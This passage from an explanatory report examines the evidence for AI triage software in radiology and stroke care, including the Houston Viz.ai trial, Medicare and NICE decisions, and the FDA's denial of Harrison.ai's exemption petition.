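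Hiding flags at random is better than any of these. Turnaround times vary so much that reliably detecting a 20-minute saving would take about 1,100 flagged scans in each group, based on the spread in Rochester. At that hospital's rate of 122 flagged scans in two weeks, the trial would last less than nine months. Some hospitals might object to withholding alerts about possible brain bleeds, but patients whose alerts were hidden would still get the care that every patient got before the software arrived. A trial at several hospitals with different queues could also test whether QuCAD predicts where the software works, if the researchers set QuCAD's inputs, including the number of radiologists, before they saw the results.

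## Time to treatment and patient outcomes

A faster report is useful only if it improves the patient's health. Accuracy, alert speed, waiting time and report turnaround are surrogate endpoints, which researchers measure in place of the outcomes patients care about, such as surviving a stroke or being able to speak after it. Researchers use surrogates because studying outcomes takes longer and usually requires far more patients.

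A surrogate that predicts the outcome can still be a poor measure of whether a treatment helps. People with frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so in the 1980s doctors often prescribed drugs to suppress the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that some of these drugs suppressed the irregular beats but increased deaths. A surrogate is therefore good only if improving it also improves the outcome by a predictable amount.

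### When do saved minutes reach the patient?

For triage software, the link can be written as a rough formula:

health gained = minutes saved in reading × share of those minutes that reach treatment × health gained per minute of earlier treatment

The result is above zero only if three conditions hold:

1. The reading is the bottleneck, meaning that treatment would otherwise have had to wait for it.
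2. The later steps, such as calling a surgeon or moving the patient, start sooner because the reading did.
3. Earlier treatment changes the outcome.

In the head CT example at the start, the report came out at 10:20 instead of 10:50, and treatment started at 10:50 instead of 11:20. If the operating room is in use until 11:10, treatment can start only ten minutes sooner instead of 30. The earlier report doesn't make treatment start any sooner if the room is in use until 11:30, or if the room is free but nobody looks at the report until 10:50.

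A queueing model covers only the wait for a radiologist. The busy, short-staffed hospitals where triage shortens that wait the most may also be short of nurses and operating rooms, so patients there could still wait a long time for treatment.

### The value of a minute in stroke

When a clot blocks a large artery in the brain, doctors can thread a catheter up from the groin and pull the clot out, a procedure called thrombectomy. They may also give a clot-dissolving drug. According to *Artificial intelligence (AI)-derived software to help clinical decision making in stroke* (2024), guidance from NICE, which advises England's National Health Service, doctors have to start the drug within 4.5 hours of the first symptoms. They should offer thrombectomy as soon as possible to patients who were last known to be well within the past 6 hours, and consider it for those last known to be well up to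 24 hours ago.

In its 2018 decision on ContaCT (copy on Innolitics' website), the FDA cited an estimate from a 2017 paper by Meretoja and colleagues that each minute saved between the onset of a stroke and thrombectomy gives the patient an average of 4.2 extra days of healthy life. NeurologyLive reported this result as a gain of three months of disability-free life for every 20 minutes saved, and up to two years per hour for younger patients with severe strokes.

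Meretoja and colleagues estimated these figures with a model. They took the ages, stroke severities and outcomes of patients treated in Helsinki, applied the effect of delay from pooled thrombectomy trials, and projected how many years each patient would live with and without disability.

Those trials randomized whether patients had a thrombectomy, but not how soon they had it. Patients treated sooner may have differed in other ways. For example, a hospital that starts thrombectomies quickly may also provide better care afterward, in which case the model would overestimate the benefit of speed.

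Later estimates agree that faster treatment helps but differ on how much. NeurologyLive reported a 2020 model by Kunz and colleagues in which treating patients ten minutes sooner added 39 days of disability-free life (95% prediction interval 23 to 53 days), or 3.9 days per minute. *Quantified health and cost effects of faster endovascular treatment*, a Dutch model of 69-year-old patients, gives 1.3 days per minute. It counts only the first five years after the stroke, while Meretoja and colleagues counted the patient's whole remaining life, so its estimate may be compatible with theirs. The Dutch model also drew its outcomes from a registry of 2,892 patients in routine care.

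In an Australian registry, patients who had a thrombectomy did only slightly better after three months than patients who did not, and the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.181), according to *Reduced Impact of Endovascular Thrombectomy on Disability in Real-World Practice*. Doctors chose whom to treat, so this comparison is much weaker evidence than a trial. But if thrombectomy helps less in routine care than in trials, each minute saved there probably helps less too.

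ContaCT notified specialists 51.4 minutes sooner on average, and the FDA's decision also cites an estimate by Meretoja and colleagues that each minute of earlier treatment adds 4.2 days of healthy life. The FDA was right not to multiply these numbers to get 216 days, because Viz.ai had measured earlier notification, not earlier treatment.

### A randomized trial in Houston

The best evidence on how much earlier treatment starts with triage software comes from Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*. They tested Viz.ai's software, which the FDA had authorized as ContaCT, at four Houston-area stroke centers between January 2021 and February 2022.

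The trial had a stepped-wedge design, in which all the hospitals start without the alerts and switch them on one at a time. The team drew the order at random, except that the academic hospital went last because it had many trainees to prepare. All four hospitals sent their scans to the software from the start, but staff received no alerts until their hospital's activation date. The team could therefore compare hospitals with and without alerts over the same period, which a simple before-and-after study cannot do.

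The trial included 243 patients who came through the emergency department and had a thrombectomy. It left out patients transferred from other hospitals, because doctors usually decide on thrombectomy before the transfer. The main measure was the time from arrival to the start of the procedure.

| | Before activation (140 patients) | After activation (103 patients) | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
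|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival to thrombectomy, median minutes | 100 | 88 | −11.2 (−18.2 to −4.2) |
| First CT to thrombectomy, median minutes | 85 | 72 | −9.8 (−16.9 to −2.6) |
| Arrival to clot-dissolving drug, median minutes | 30 | 28 | −3.5 (−9.1 to 2.2) |
| Hospital stay, median days | 7 | 6 | −0.4 (−2.6 to 1.7) |
| Independent after 90 days | 32% | 42% | Odds ratio 1.3 (0.42 to 4.0) |
| Died | 31% | 13% | Not adjusted (p < 0.001) |

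Thrombectomy started about 11 minutes sooner. When the team also adjusted for gradual changes over the 14 months, the estimate barely changed, but its confidence interval widened to between half a minute and 22 minutes. Even that interval may be too narrow because the study included only four hospitals.

The time to treatment with the clot-dissolving drug helps separate the software's effect from a general speed-up in stroke care. Doctors decide whether to give the drug from a plain CT scan, before the software has analyzed the angiogram, so an alert about a blocked artery should not speed up that treatment much. If the hospitals had been getting faster at treating strokes in general, patients should have received the drug sooner too. They received it 3.5 minutes sooner, a difference that may be due to chance. This supports the view that the software caused most of the improvement, although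 the confidence interval is too wide to rule out a general speed-up of several minutes.

The phone application that delivered the alerts in the trial also let staff view the images and message the whole stroke team. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues suggest that this helped teams prepare in parallel instead of one after another, and that staff may have worked faster because colleagues could see how a case was progressing. The trial can't separate these effects from the effect of the alert, and a device that only reorders a worklist should not be expected to match the result.

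The saving in Houston was 11 minutes rather than 51, probably because waiting for the radiologist's reading had delayed treatment only slightly. Physicians at these hospitals assessed every emergency stroke in person during the day and by video at night, so a doctor was probably looking for a blockage before the radiologist called. There was also little room for a larger saving, because the median time from the first CT to thrombectomy was only 85 minutes before the software was activated. If an hour of that had been spent waiting for a notification, the team would have had only about 25 minutes to move the patient, prepare the room and begin.

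### Did the patients do better?

The trial did not show that patients did better. More patients were independent (able to look after themselves) after 90 days, but the confidence interval extends from a large harm to a large benefit. The interval is about twice as wide as expected for 243 patients, so the team probably lacked 90-day results for many of them.

The 11 minutes saved in Houston should have had only a small effect on outcomes. *Success with incrementally faster times to endovascular therapy (SWIFT-EVT)*, a meta-analysis of five studies, found that each hour saved raises the odds of independence by 25% if thrombectomy starts within four and a half hours of the stroke. At that rate, saving 11 minutes would raise the share of independent patients in Houston from 32% to about 33%. A trial would need roughly 40,000 patients in each group to detect this difference reliably, and the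 four Houston hospitals would take about 400 years to enroll them. Comparing patients across the whole disability scale would require fewer patients, but still more than a few hundred.

The models can translate the 11.2 minutes into healthy life, with the same reservations as before:

| Model | Healthy life per minute (days) | From 11.2 minutes (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Meretoja and colleagues | 4.2 | 47 |
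| Kunz and colleagues | 3.9 | 44 |
| Dutch model, first five years only | 1.3 | 15 |

Even the lowest figure is a worthwhile gain from a piece of software, but it is a projection.

The fall in deaths is much harder to explain by the time saved. At the earlier rate, about 32 of the 103 patients treated after activation would have died, but 13 did. If each of the 19 additional survivors gained only three years of life, the average gain across all 103 patients would be about 200 days, more than four times what the most generous model predicts from the time saved.

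Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues point out that fewer of the later patients had a blocked internal carotid artery or serious bleeding after the procedure, both of which predict death. At the earlier rates, the later group would have had about eight more carotid blockages and three more serious bleeds. Even if all 11 patients would have died, a drop of eight deaths would remain unexplained. The later patients also had slightly less visible brain damage on their first scan. A mixture of healthier patients and chance seems a more likely explanation for the drop than the software, and a hospital shouldn't expect its own death rate to fall by more than half.

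If a direct test of outcomes in stroke needs tens of thousands of patients, regulators and hospitals will have to rely on time to treatment, and there is good evidence that it affects disability. This is the strongest argument for using a surrogate in stroke. It does not justify using time to notification, because most of the minutes saved by earlier notification may be lost before treatment starts.

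### Other stroke studies

In *Impact of an automated large vessel occlusion detection tool on clinical workflow*, Soun, Zolyan and colleagues (2023) found that radiologists at a California hospital reported CT angiograms sooner after the hospital introduced the triage software RAPID LVO. However, door-to-treatment times did not change significantly, and some patient outcomes were better before the software was introduced. Report turnaround was therefore a poor surrogate for time to treatment and patient outcomes at that hospital, even though stroke patients need treatment quickly.

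Most other studies compare one hospital before and after it introduced the software. *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke* (Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports faster treatment among 222 thrombectomy patients at a center that installed Viz.ai's product in July 2020. One of the six researchers works for Viz.ai. Stroke centers are always trying to shorten treatment times because their certification depends partly on them. In Houston, times were falling by about two and a half minutes a year before the software was activated, though that trend was too weak to distinguish from zero. Over the four years of the 2025 study, a trend of that size would by itself produce a difference of about five minutes between the periods before and after installation.

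*Artificial intelligence in transitional care*, a review published in January 2026, describes a similar study by Field and colleagues of 262 patients. After the software was introduced, thrombectomy started 15 minutes sooner at the main stroke center, which is close to the Houston result. Patients from smaller hospitals that used the software also reached the center 37 minutes sooner.

The time saved for transferred patients may matter more. The FDA's 2018 decision cites a median of 202 minutes from stroke onset to restored blood flow for patients taken directly to a hospital that performs thrombectomies, and 311.5 minutes for patients taken elsewhere first. A small hospital is also less likely to have a stroke specialist looking at the scan, so waiting for a reading is more likely to delay treatment there. But the Houston trial excluded transferred patients, so the evidence is weaker in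 the setting where the software may save the most time.

In their 2024 article, Thompson and colleagues wrote that triage devices "have been shown to improve patient treatment and clinical outcomes". For stroke, the claim about treatment is well supported, but the claim about clinical outcomes is stronger than the Houston trial, the best-designed of these studies, can support.

### Brain bleeding and suspected embolism

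Most studies of triage for brain bleeding follow cases only until the radiologist issues the report, so they can't show whether a surgeon operated sooner or a doctor stopped a blood thinner in time. Both could matter to a patient whose bleed is growing, but a patient with a small, stable bleed may need only observation.

Petry and colleagues looked beyond the radiology report and found shorter hospital stays for patients with brain bleeding and for those with pulmonary embolism after their hospital adopted a triage system. Stays may be shorter because patients recover faster, but they can also be shorter because beds are scarce or patients die sooner, so length of stay needs to be considered alongside deaths and disability.

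When doctors suspect an embolism, they can start a blood thinner before the scan if they think a clot is likely. Those patients don't have to wait for the reading to start treatment. That may be one reason Schmuelling and colleagues saw no significant change even in the steps after the report.

### Clots found by chance

Waiting for a radiologist to read the scan delays treatment more clearly in incidental embolism than in stroke. Because no one suspects a clot, treatment can't start until a radiologist opens the scan. At the cancer center that Topff and colleagues studied, the software cut the typical wait from days to hours.

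It is less certain whether later steps start sooner. Almost all of the patients were outpatients who had gone home, so someone had to see the report, reach the patient and prescribe a blood thinner. That could happen the same day if the radiologist phones the patient's doctor. If the report goes into an inbox that the doctor checks only before the next appointment, much of the time saved is lost. The study measured time only until the final report, so its results would be the same in either case.

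Blood thinners mainly prevent further clots, so the benefit of starting them earlier depends on how likely another clot is in the meantime. Suppose, for illustration, that 6% of untreated patients would have a serious new clot within a month, with the risk spread evenly over 30 days, and that the drug prevented all of them. Starting it five days earlier would spare one patient in 100, and starting it an hour earlier would spare about one in 12,000. Saving only minutes would make no meaningful difference at almost any realistic level of risk, though saving days would.

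The same reasoning suggests that finding the clot at all matters more than finding it quickly, since a patient may go untreated indefinitely if the report doesn't mention it. At the cancer center, the drop in missed clots may therefore have mattered more than the faster reports.

### Screening mammograms

In most clinics, mammography fails at least one of the three conditions, and often all of them. A radiologist may not read a screening exam until the next day, but the woman then needs separate appointments for further images, perhaps a biopsy, and finally treatment. If the next free appointment for further images is two weeks away, reading the exam on Monday instead of Tuesday brings that appointment forward by a day at most.

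A day also makes little difference to the disease. If a tumor doubles in volume every six months, it grows by about 0.4% in a day. Fast-growing cancers would grow more, but a day is still short compared with the year or two between screening exams.

Triage could help most here if clinics also changed the steps that follow it. If the software flags an exam while the woman is still at the clinic, a radiologist could read it at once and the clinic could take any extra images during the same visit. That might save her weeks of waiting and a second trip, and some women who would never have come back might get the images they need. Same-day follow-up would also require a radiologist and an available machine on short notice, mostly for healthy women, since nearly all of cmTriage's flags at its default threshold would be false alarms.

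A clinic could test this by measuring the time to biopsy and the share of women who miss their follow-up, neither of which it can infer from an AUC above 0.95.

### Medicare's decision on ContaCT

Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people over 65, usually pays hospitals a fixed amount for each type of admission. A hospital that uses an expensive new technology may lose money on the case, so Medicare sometimes makes an extra payment for the first two or three years. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, makes these add-on payments only if the technology is new, the normal payment is inadequate, and the technology is a "substantial clinical improvement" over what already exists.

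Viz.ai applied for Medicare payment for ContaCT. According to a summary of the fiscal 2021 Medicare payment rule by the consulting firm Health Policy Alternatives (2020), CMS stressed that it judges these applications by whether they show an improvement in Medicare patients, not by the FDA's standards of safety and efficacy.

Viz.ai had good evidence that earlier stroke treatment helps, but much less evidence that its software, ContaCT, led to earlier treatment. It submitted 19 publications, nine of them randomized trials. CMS objected that the trials tested stroke treatments and did not examine the time from imaging to treatment. Guidelines and a literature review supported treating strokes urgently, but CMS wrote that they didn't demonstrate how ContaCT contributed.

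CMS nevertheless approved the payment after Viz.ai sent further information and other commenters supported the application. Health Policy Alternatives' summary identifies no decisive new study. The definition of substantial clinical improvement helps explain the decision, because a technology can meet it without improving outcomes. Earlier diagnosis is enough if there is evidence that making the diagnosis affects how doctors manage the patient. Medicare's rule therefore accepted a surrogate for better outcomes, and Viz.ai based its application on that surrogate.

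The maximum payment was $1,040 per patient, or 65% of an average cost of $1,600. Hospitals buy the software by subscription, so the cost per patient depends on how often they use it. CMS worried that a few hospitals with little use could inflate the average. CMS put the total at about $20.6 million for 12,700 patients, although 12,700 payments of $1,040 would total only $13.2 million. A hospital could claim the payment for using ContaCT whether or not treatment started sooner.

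Ridley's *Will Medicare reimbursement propel radiology AI market?* described this as the first time Medicare had paid for a radiology AI algorithm. CMS renewed the payment in August 2021, according to Endovascular Today's *Viz.ai’s Viz LVO Stroke Triage Module Receives Renewed CMS New Technology Add-On* (2021). The Houston results came out two years later. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues gave the payment as one reason the trial hospitals hesitated to withhold the software for long.

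### A stricter test from fiscal 2028

From fiscal 2021, devices in the FDA's Breakthrough Devices Program, which is for certain especially promising products, could qualify for add-on payments from CMS without passing the test of clinical improvement. CMS has now ended this exemption, starting with applications for 2028, according to the American College of Cardiology's notice *CMS Releases 2027 IPPS Final Rule* (2026). Becker's Spine Review's *CMS repeals breakthrough device fast track for new tech payments* reports that 16 of the 19 new add-on payments for 2027 relied on the exemption. Devices with the designation by September 30, 2026 can use it for two more years if the FDA authorizes them by May 1, 2028.

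The dispute over the repeal was partly about surrogate endpoints. MedPAC, which advises Congress on Medicare, argued that the program should not pay more for technologies not yet proven to improve outcomes. Another commenter cited research on Breakthrough Devices that had received a similar outpatient payment, in which half of the main endpoints were surrogates.

Manufacturers replied that they can't meet the standard in time, because a device cleared through a 510(k) may reach the market without a clinical trial, and the two or three years in which it counts as new are too short to run one. ContaCT's history partly supports them, since the first hospital installed it in January 2019 and the Houston trial appeared in September 2023. But ContaCT received the extra payment without that trial, so the standard could be met. CMS also answered that its rules allow many kinds of evidence and that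 Medicare still covers a technology that doesn't get the extra payment.

The repeal will change little for makers of triage software if CMS accepts a shorter time to notification under the provision on earlier diagnosis. If CMS instead asks for evidence that treatment started sooner, many manufacturers will need a kind of study that the FDA has not required of them. The question will probably come up, since *FY2027 IPPS Final Rule Detailed Summary* reports several applications for subscription-based technologies in the latest round.

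### What NICE found missing

NICE reviewed 13 AI products for stroke, including some that do more than triage, and published its guidance in January 2024. The NHS may use three of them, e-Stroke, RapidAI and Viz, while researchers collect more evidence. The other ten are for research only. NICE added Viz to the recommended group in May 2024, after the software gained a higher class of European safety marking.

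NICE found no acceptable evidence on how accurate the software is when a clinician reviews the scan with it, which is the only way the NHS is supposed to use it. For the three recommended products, some studies suggested that patients got treatment faster or more often, but NICE could not tell how much of this was due to the software. It asked for evidence on four points:

- whether the software helps clinicians identify patients who should have thrombectomy or the clot-dissolving drug
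- how often it fails to analyze a scan, and why
- how it affects the time to treatment
- how it affects the number of people treated

The guidance appeared four months after the Houston trial, but NICE may have closed its evidence review before the trial was published. The trial provides evidence on the time to thrombectomy but not on the number of people treated, because it included only patients who had the procedure.

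The number of patients who have a thrombectomy could matter more than how soon they have it. In the models, having the procedure 11 minutes sooner gives a patient a few more weeks of healthy life, while a patient who would otherwise have missed it may avoid severe disability. In NICE's economic model, a small increase in thrombectomies would probably make the software cost-effective. The time measures used for clearance would not detect such an increase.

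The low price also helps explain why NICE was willing to go ahead on weak evidence. A large stroke center pays about £30,000 a year for Viz.ai's product. In the Dutch model, each minute saved is worth €309 per patient, so an 11-minute saving would cover the license with roughly ten thrombectomies a year. NICE values a year of healthy life less than the Dutch researchers did, so it would take more patients to justify the price, but a busy center would still have enough. The calculation holds only if the software causes the time saving, so NICE wants evidence that it does.

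Aidoc is on the research-only list, despite its many FDA clearances, because NICE restricted products with no evidence on time or access to treatment.

### Three different questions

The three bodies did not simply apply a stricter or looser version of the same test.

| | Question | Compared with | Treatment of time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, 510(k) | Is the device substantially equivalent to one already on the market? | The predicate device | Accepts alert speed similar to the predicate's |
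| Medicare | Does it substantially improve diagnosis or treatment for Medicare patients? | Existing services | Accepted earlier diagnosis for ContaCT |
| NICE | Should the NHS use it, given its benefits and cost? | Clinicians working without AI | Wants evidence on the time to treatment |

The FDA decides whether a company may sell a device for a stated purpose, which for triage software is notifying clinicians. It doesn't weigh the price. Two devices can notify clinicians equally well even if neither helps patients at a particular hospital. Medicare and NICE help decide how public money is spent, so they have to consider what patients gain over the care they would get anyway.

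The FDA can therefore clear a product that NICE limits to research without the two decisions conflicting. Problems arise when people treat an answer to one question, such as whether software speeds up diagnosis, as an answer to another, such as whether patients recover better. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues, for instance, wrote that Medicare had awarded its payment in recognition of improved patient outcomes. But Viz.ai had based its case to Medicare on earlier diagnosis, and Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues' own trial, the most rigorous test of the software so far, could not establish that patients recovered better.

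## Evidence before clearance or after it

A manufacturer can measure accuracy and alert speed before any hospital uses its device, but how long patients wait depends on the hospital. The FDA therefore has to decide what the evidence should show, when to ask for it and who should produce it. Someone who thinks waiting time is the right measure could still oppose requiring data on it before clearance.

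If the FDA requires too little evidence before clearance, hospitals may buy software that saves no time, but if it requires too much, patients go without software that would have helped them. The main positions differ in which of these errors they make more likely.

### Accuracy and alert speed are enough

The best argument for this position is that manufacturers should have to prove only what they control, and they don't control staffing or whether radiologists open flagged scans first. In the earlier queueing example, the same device saved one minute in a quiet department and 27 minutes in a busy one, so a single estimate of time saved, made before clearance, would be wrong for at least one of them.

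Harrison.ai took this position in practice when it concluded that its accuracy results established effective triage, and the FDA has cleared other devices on similar evidence. The test is inexpensive because a manufacturer can run it on a few hundred stored scans. Each hospital then has to work out for itself whether the device saves time, and some will buy software that doesn't.

One reply is that if time savings vary, manufacturers should report how, particularly since the regulation uses improved time to review as its example of effective triage.

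### Add a modeled estimate

With little extra work, a manufacturer that has measured its device's accuracy can enter the results into QuCAD, the FDA's queueing model, to estimate how much time the device would save. The estimate would help hospitals judge whether the device is worth buying, and the newer version of the model could also estimate how much longer other patients would wait. The FDA scientists who built these tools come closest to this position, but the agency has not required such estimates.

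The model could predict a precise time saving that no hospital achieves. With the Chicago hospital's data, the predicted saving falls from 30 minutes to two if four radiologists are reading instead of three. Requiring standard workloads, as suggested earlier, would stop manufacturers from picking the most flattering figure. Two devices with the same accuracy would then get the same estimates, so the FDA could publish one table for all manufacturers. The table would work for simple cases, but a manufacturer would still need to run the model itself if its device covered several diseases or analyzed only part of the reading list.

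### Require a clinical study first

Only a study in a working hospital can show whether radiologists act on the flags. Among the public comments on Harrison.ai's petition, *NCHR Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices* (2026), from the nonprofit think tank National Center for Health Research, comes close to this position. It argues that accuracy on old scans does not demonstrate a clinical benefit, and that software that influences urgent triage should stay under premarket review unless "robust prospective evidence" supports an exemption. This is narrower than requiring a study for every clearance, and the center was concerned with patient outcomes rather than time saved.

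The best example in favor of requiring evidence before clearance is older software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. Clinics adopted it widely before anyone had good evidence that it helped patients. Later research found more recalls and false positives with it, and a large 2015 analysis found that it made radiologists no more accurate. Detection software like this can do harm that triage software shouldn't. But clinics could just as easily use a triage device for years without checking whether it helps.

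Companies and hospitals rarely run such studies unprompted. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials and found three that had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. These figures cover all kinds of medical AI and probably leave out unregistered studies, such as the before-and-after comparisons of triage software.

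A study takes longer when the disease is rarer. The randomized trial outlined earlier would need about 2,200 flagged scans to detect a 20-minute saving reliably. A hospital with one flag a day would take six years to collect them, and ten such hospitals together would take about seven months. By comparison, the FDA took about three months to clear Annalise Enterprise. A useful device could also fail a trial because the participating hospitals had short queues.

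Opponents can also argue that radiologists still read every scan, so a useless triage device usually does less harm than a bad diagnostic one. If so, patients could lose more from a long delay than they gain from the study.

### Measure the benefit in use

The most direct way to measure waiting time is in hospitals after clearance, because that is where the waiting occurs. Monitoring could also reveal changes that a premarket study would miss. For example, the software might stop saving time once a department hires more radiologists.

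Harrison.ai is the clearest supporter of gathering some evidence after clearance. In its petition, it proposed "moving some evaluation to post-market", as quoted in Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*. But the company wanted more flexibility in testing, and its main terms cover the software's performance, not the time it saves.

Hospitals would have to collect much of the evidence after clearance, and they might never get a clear answer. Once radiologists can see every flag, there is no comparison group, and a company whose device is selling well has little reason to create one. The best solution is to build a comparison into the first months of use. The Houston trial did this by switching on Viz.ai's alerts at one hospital at a time.

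### What Harrison.ai asked for

The petition tested how much evidence the FDA would accept after clearance rather than before it. The consulting firm Rubrum Advising filed it for Harrison.ai in October 2025. Under the proposed terms, which the FDA set out in the Federal Register (2025), a company with at least one cleared triage device could have sold new ones without a 510(k). Similar terms would have applied to detection and diagnosis software, but a triage clearance would not have exempted those types, according to Carey's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*. The product codes involved account for about 15% of the clearances on the FDA's list of AI devices, according to the company's announcement, *Harrison.ai Submits FDA Petition to Increase US Access to Innovative Radiology AI* (2025).

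In exchange, the company would have to:

- monitor the device's performance after sale
- let users export the software's results
- put the instructions for use inside the software
- sell only to sites that train their users

All the existing special controls would have stayed in force. A company would still have needed evidence of effective triage, but it would have decided for itself, before selling the device, whether that evidence was good enough.

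Harrison.ai argued that US rules push companies to sell stripped-down products. Quibim, another vendor, agreed, writing in its comment that companies had to seek narrow clearances for single findings. This complaint is weaker for triage than it was, since hospitals can now buy triage products that cover nine, 10 or 14 findings. But Harrison.ai's response to the denial, *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, describes software that checks a chest X-ray for more than 100.

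In the last days of the first Trump administration, officials proposed exempting broad classes of AI and computer-aided detection software from 510(k) review. The Biden administration dropped the plan, according to the AuntMinnie headline *Biden administration nixes FDA plan to lift reviews of AI software*.

The FDA also had a deadline, because by law the exemption takes effect automatically if the agency fails to answer this kind of petition within 180 days. It answered less than three weeks before the deadline.

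### What the radiologists objected to

The American College of Radiology (2026) passed on its members' concerns about the petition and listed changes it would want if the FDA granted it, but did not ask the FDA to reject it outright. Members doubted that one clearance shows a company can build other devices well. They also worried that the work of checking devices would shift to hospitals and practices, which receive no dedicated payment for it. Large institutions might cope, but small practices would have to rely on the manufacturer's assurances.

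The college also pointed out that exempt devices would have no public 510(k) summary. For triage software, this would remove the main public source of accuracy figures and alert times. The college wanted a public replacement that included summaries of results after sale.

The college's strongest proposal was a national registry run by an independent body. Manufacturers would make their devices compatible with it, and only hospitals that agreed to contribute data could use the devices. The college runs one such registry, Assess-AI, so it has an interest in the proposal. But its criticism of the alternative, the FDA's existing database of device problems, is convincing. That database depends on people filing complaints, and a radiologist who disagrees with the software usually just writes the imaging report without filing one.

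The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) opposed the petition. It argued that radiology AI can fail without any visible malfunction, for example through "inappropriate triage". Performance also depends on the patients, the scanners and the workflow, so one product's success doesn't guarantee that the next will work. The society considered monitoring after sale too underdeveloped to replace premarket review.

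Manufacturers were divided. Radiology Business reported that Lunit supported the petition, arguing that repeated 510(k)s from an experienced company add little safety. RevealDx asked the FDA to reject it entirely, partly because no one has established how well monitoring works for these products.

### Why the FDA said no

The FDA gave its reasons in a 16-page letter on April 1, 2026. According to *This Week at FDA* (Al-Faruque, 2026), the agency argued that the exemption would be against the public interest and that the law did not allow it.

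Carey reports the FDA's view that much of what a company learns in developing software for one condition may not carry over to another. This includes understanding the clinical workflow, the software's intended benefits and the risks to patients, as well as how to collect a representative dataset and settle the correct answer for each scan. The FDA explicitly applied this view to triage software. Its position was stricter than the radiologists' proposal, which would have let a company with a cleared chest CT device use the exemption for an abdominal CT device of the same type.

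The FDA also cited a product code for which it had put every cleared submission on hold, partly over performance testing. (A hold pauses the review until the company supplies more information.) Many of these companies already had a clearance for similar software. This is good evidence that experience does not prevent testing problems, but the code may not cover triage software. The FDA didn't name it and called it a "CAD" code, a term it used separately from "CADt" elsewhere in the letter.

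In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, Harrison.ai drew the opposite lesson, arguing that if even experienced companies always fall short, the FDA should reconsider what it asks for. The hold rate alone doesn't show who is right, because either poor testing by the companies or excessive demands by the FDA could produce it.

The last major point concerned one of the FDA's criteria for an exemption, that users would readily detect harmful changes in the device or that such changes would not materially increase the risk. Harrison.ai argued that radiologists would notice errors because they look at the images themselves. The FDA replied that nobody may know the true diagnosis until after the software has contributed to a mistake. With a screening mammogram, for example, a physician may need a biopsy to tell a correct flag from a false one.

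A device's failure to save time is even harder to notice, because a radiologist who opens a flagged scan can't tell how long it would have waited without the flag.

### What the dispute means for time evidence

The argument was mainly about whether the FDA should review new devices before sale. Neither radiology society asked the FDA to require proof of time saved, and Harrison.ai did not offer any. The denial therefore left the evidence standard unchanged, and manufacturers of triage software can still rely on accuracy and alert speed.

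The FDA's reasoning raises a problem for that standard, though. If a company's understanding of workflow and benefits may not carry over from one condition to another, an estimate of time saved may not either. That weakens comparisons like the one Aidoc made between its software for blocked brain arteries and a predicate for brain bleeding. The FDA was writing about companies' experience, not predicates, and it still reviews each comparison in a 510(k). But by the same logic, it should ask companies why they expect the two kinds of scan to wait equally long.

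Harrison.ai's response has a similar tension. The company endorsed proposals to use standalone tests as the main evidence, instead of studies with radiologists, and to count faster workflow as a core clinical benefit. Each proposal is defensible, but a standalone test can't show that the workflow got faster. Counting speed as a benefit requires measuring it with radiologists at work.

### Predetermined change control plans

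The FDA suggested that companies could achieve some of Harrison.ai's aims with a predetermined change control plan. In such a plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make to a device, how it will develop and test them, and their possible benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new 510(k).

For triage software, a plan might allow the company to retrain the algorithm each year, as long as sensitivity and specificity stay above 80% and alerts still arrive within three minutes. Adding a new disease would usually need its own submission, because it changes what the device is for. For this reason, Harrison.ai welcomed the suggestion but said it did not solve the main problem.

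A plan with only accuracy limits could also allow an update that makes some patients wait longer. Suppose an update raises sensitivity from 90% to 95% but lowers specificity from 90% to 83%. In the busy one-radiologist department, the mean wait would fall from about 13 minutes to 12 for patients with the disease, but rise from about 47 minutes to 50 for unflagged patients. The update would meet both accuracy limits, and nobody would have to report the longer waits. The FDA could prevent this by requiring the plan to limit the share of scans the software flags.

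Few companies seem to use these plans so far. Innolitics' *Year in Review* counts them in 8 of 92 cardiology AI clearances in 2025, though the share for triage software could differ. RSNA wants the FDA to require the plans, with a full version history for each device. It also wants hospitals to be able to report problems directly to the FDA, because a vendor may not see how its product interacts with other companies' software on the same worklist.

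### Monitoring after clearance

The FDA acknowledged the limits of premarket tests in its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), where it wrote that companies evaluate many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are "not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". It asked how hospitals and companies measure performance in use, which data they rely on, such as device logs, and what prompts them to investigate further. It also asked how users' behavior affects performance over time. The comment period closed on December 1, 2025.

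The request was not guidance, and none of its questions is about time saved. A hospital could answer all of them with accuracy data alone. The question about users' behavior comes closest, because a triage device has no benefit if the radiologist ignores its flags.

The FDA has been slow to set formal expectations. In draft guidance published in January 2025, it wrote that manufacturers should generally have a plan for monitoring performance after sale (quoted in HealthExec, *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*). The guidance was still unfinished in October 2026, when the agency made it a priority for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). MedTech Dive (2026) reported that the FDA's device center had issued only one final guidance on AI in 2025, on change control plans, and that staff cuts had affected its AI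 experts.

The most concrete step came on December 3, 2026, when the nonprofit safety organization ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. Yesil (2026) writes in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* that ECRI will form an advisory group of hospitals, analyze 12 months of data and publish the results on public dashboards. Recruitment runs through March 2027. If the 12 months start only after that, the first full results will not appear before spring 2028.

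ECRI could include waiting times, but it would have to plan for them from the start because its existing network for reporting problems would not be enough. ECRI asks hospitals to report incidents in which AI may have contributed to an error or created a risk, so they would have no reason to report an alert that simply saved no time.

### What hospitals would have to log

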